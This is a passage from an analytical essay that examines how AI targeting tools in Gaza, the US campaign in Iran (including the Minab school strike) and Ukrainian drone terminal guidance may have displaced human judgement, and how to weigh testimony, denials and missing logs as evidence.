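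According to the Post, Israeli analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that even the person who prepared the report may not have known. A commander relying on such a report can't give an algorithm's findings the extra scrutiny they might need, or later say how many targets came from an algorithm.

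### Counting civilians by their phones

One soldier told the Post how his unit estimated civilian casualties, to assess proportionality, for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts derived the number of people in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided it by the number estimated to live there. If a building's occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

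Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a related tool that used phone locations to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza, where more than a million people lived. Phone locations can show that a district has emptied, but they are a poor guide to whether a single building has. The soldier pointed out that the formula ignored phones that were off or out of power, and children who had no phone. If 40 of a building's 80 residents are still at home but only 20 of them have a working phone, the formula gives 25 per cent instead of 50, and the light is green.

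Somebody chose the 25 per cent threshold, so the green light depended on a human judgement. If the soldier is right that nobody had allowed for the children, that judgement fails the conditions for earlier judgement. The commander still made the decision, but used a coloured light instead of an estimate of how many people would die. The soldier thought that without AI the military might have telephoned residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

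Other decisions about civilian deaths in Gaza were plainly human. Mimran said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the figure in the later war at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, and The New York Times reported 20. The military says its assessments comply with the law. Accepting more civilian deaths per target explains part of the death toll, whatever software was used, so the toll alone can't show that human judgement was displaced.

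### Iran: choosing from a list that people wrote

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in roughly the first month, with help from the Maven Smart System. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

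"Suggested" could mean several things. A former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialist analysts designate a building as a target, often years in advance and with several layers of oversight. The entry goes into a database and may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. According to the official, planners can then use tools such as Claude to generate target lists from the database and adjust them to favour, for example, targets that are close or easy to destroy.

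If the first day's targets were chosen this way, people had nominated them and software helped decide which ones came up for attack. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly produced the names itself. Ranking can still displace judgement, though, and neither distance nor the probability of destruction indicates whether an entry is still correct. A building that an analyst identified correctly ten years ago would rank the same even if it had since changed hands.

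The pace of the opening strikes does not prove that staff lacked time to consider each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the rate at which weapons landed. The United States chose when to start the war, so staff could have reviewed the opening targets over the preceding weeks. Advance review is a less plausible explanation later in the campaign, because forces still hit hundreds of targets a day and some of these must have been new.

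In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who studies military AI, said that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He may well be right, but he gave no review times, and official statements don't give them either. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This presents the leaders as the ones who decide. The Department of War did the same in June when it launched Agent Network. Neither statement gave the number of reviewers or the number of recommendations they refused.

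Sources quoted by Axios said that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". Israel's list had also run low, in much less time, so it is hard to find a fair baseline for either campaign.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined an early part of Maven's history, American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians, and reported harm rose when it was introduced. The rise may have had other causes, and data on civilian harm don't show who made the decisions.

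### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Years before the strike, an American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note. Investigators found that others missed the note and that the military's systems did not communicate with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

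The official account came out slowly and mostly through leaks. In March, the preliminary investigation pointed to American responsibility and outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and CENTCOM declined to tell the paper whether AI had played a role. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official told CNN that the later delay came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers. CNN's sources also said that commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency".

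More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. In a letter dated 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. The office also asked what procedures exist for reviewing a target once someone has raised a concern. An auditor would ask much the same questions. In late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

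A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the idea that a weapon aimed at the naval facility had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the same experts accused Tehran of crimes against humanity. The finding that the school building was the target fits the American leaks, since an outdated entry would have sent the weapon there. Whether anyone who approved the strike knew that the building was a school is a separate question.

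Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the intelligence passed through software.

People have made at least three claims about AI's role, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The first is that software mistook the school for a military building. No public evidence supports this, and the error appears to have been in a target entry that people had made and failed to update. The second is that Maven or Claude picked the entry for the first day's list. This is plausible given how planners reportedly built such lists, but nobody has established it for this target. The third is that people trusted the system too much to check it. O'Connor mentions press reports that cited American officials and blamed "over-reliance on AI" alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings,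 but without the Pentagon's findings this is an allegation.

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials said people were at fault. They also said analysts can check a target by comparing old and new satellite images for small changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Without it, a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Amnesty International UK wants investigators to examine how AI may have contributed at every stage. This is sensible because a ranking tool could have affected the outcome even if it classified nothing.

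"Humans, not AI" also oversimplifies whose judgement counted. An analyst looked at this site, noticed the changes and wrote them down. That reading of the evidence was better than the one in the database, but it changed nothing. A years-old judgement that no longer fitted the building settled the matter instead. The analyst's judgement was therefore peripheral, by the test of whether a person's honest reading could alter the outcome. The reviewers who relied on the stale entry also contributed little if they formed no view of their own.

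This is harder to call displacement, because the same thing could have happened with a paper card index. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He worries that AI will speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks. A military that can strike a thousand targets in a day will reach the wrong entries on its target list sooner and have less time to learn from one mistake before making the next.

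### Ukraine: the last few hundred metres

Both sides in Ukraine use small attack drones that a pilot steers by watching the drone's video. Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and so does the ground when the drone drops low to attack. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue its attack without the link. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen while the link still works, and software then follows that object in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

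The pilot has decided that the vehicle is military, that the attack is worth the expected harm and that now is the time, but loses the chance to stop it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 400 metres in 20 seconds, and if a family walks out from behind the vehicle in that time, nobody can call the attack off. As long as the scene doesn't change, the pilot still makes two of the three legal judgements, distinction and proportionality, but can no longer carry out part of the third, the duty to take precautions. The F-16 pilot who released a satellite-guided bomb through cloud had given up at least as much.

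The Ukrainian pilot chooses the target, and the drone acts alone for the last 20 seconds. This is close to the reverse of what +972's source described, in which Lavender selected the target and an officer then acted for 20 seconds. The pilot's judgement is much more central than the officer's to deciding which person or vehicle to attack, although many people would find the drone more alarming because nobody is controlling it when it kills.

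That holds only if the software hits what the pilot marked. If the image blurs and the tracker jumps from an armoured vehicle to an ambulance beside it, the drone hits something the pilot didn't choose. Some drones also search for targets themselves. A pilot who only confirms a box the software has drawn round a vehicle is in much the same position as a reviewer with a file. A drone that picks a new target after losing the first one meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

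Such software seems to have had clear limits in early 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone maker's estimate that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets. Missing that many gives pilots a practical reason to keep choosing targets themselves, although this is one company's estimate and the technology is changing quickly. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, also told Livingstone that the Minab strike looked to him like an attack on given coordinates, and that the main problem was the military site's proximity to the school. He had no inside knowledge of the strike.

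Terminal guidance leaves a gap in the evidence. The pilot's recording ends when the link fails and the software takes over, and the drone usually destroys any recording of its own when it explodes. An investigator may have good video of the object the pilot marked but no video of the hit. Comparing that object with the wreckage, or with video from a second drone, would show how often the drone hits what the pilot marked.

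### What anonymous testimony, denials and missing logs can show

If an officer truthfully describes approving targets after checking only that they were men, that anonymous testimony can show that the practice happened at least in the officer's unit. The officer can't know how common it was elsewhere. Six officers are a tiny part of an army, and people who talk to journalists are more likely than others to be troubled by what they saw. Anonymity isn't a reason to dismiss testimony, though. The Post's soldier withheld his name because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

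The person who thought it acceptable to halve the checking in wartime wasn't hostile to the system, which makes the complaint that people sometimes skipped the checking entirely more credible. The account of the check for men is also more credible because two news organisations heard about it, though they may have spoken to some of the same people.

An official denial is good evidence of what the rules are and what a government is willing to say. It can also contain admissions, as when Israel acknowledged producing targets automatically. But it can't show that people followed the rules unless the government publishes something others can check. Early statements can be wrong even when the speaker believes them. President Trump, for example, relied on unverified intelligence when he blamed Iran for the Minab strike, Reader Supported News reported. A refusal to comment is weaker evidence still.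 CENTCOM's silence about AI in March is consistent with an AI system having played a large part in the strike or none.

Missing logs leave open whether anyone checked the target, and who holds the records determines whose account this weakens. A soldier can't publish the access history of a target file, but the Pentagon could establish who opened the Minab entry in the days before the strike, if the system recorded it. When a government has such a record but relies on a general statement about human approval, outsiders can reasonably give that statement less weight. They can't assume the record is damning, because a government protecting its sources would also withhold it. In some cases the record may never have existed. If Israeli reports didn't separate algorithmic findings from human ones, even releasing them in full wouldn't show what share of targets the software proposed.

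### The cases against the criteria

The marks in the table show how well public evidence supports each sign of displacement. "Supported" means officials have acknowledged it, or several reports agree and no official has contradicted them. "Disputed" means insiders and officials contradict each other. "No sign" means the available evidence suggests the sign is absent.

Lavender has the most disputed entries because people who used it have described how they worked. Gospel might look just as bad, or much better, if its users had said as much. The Minab strike is marked "unknown" for error correction even though reviewers missed a serious flaw, because one miss doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, and there is nothing to compare it with. Filling in the bottom row would require records of decisions made with and without the software's advice, which have not appeared in leaks or official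 statements.

| Sign of displacement | Gospel, Gaza | Lavender, Gaza | US campaign in Iran | Minab school strike | Terminal guidance, Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposed or ranked the targets | Supported | Disputed | Supported | Unknown | No sign |
| Reviewers lacked independent or current evidence | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| Reviewers had too little time | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
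| Reviewers became worse at telling wrong targets from right ones | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| An earlier decision was out of date or didn't fit the case | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Supported | No sign |
| Reviewers gave up their disagreements with the software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
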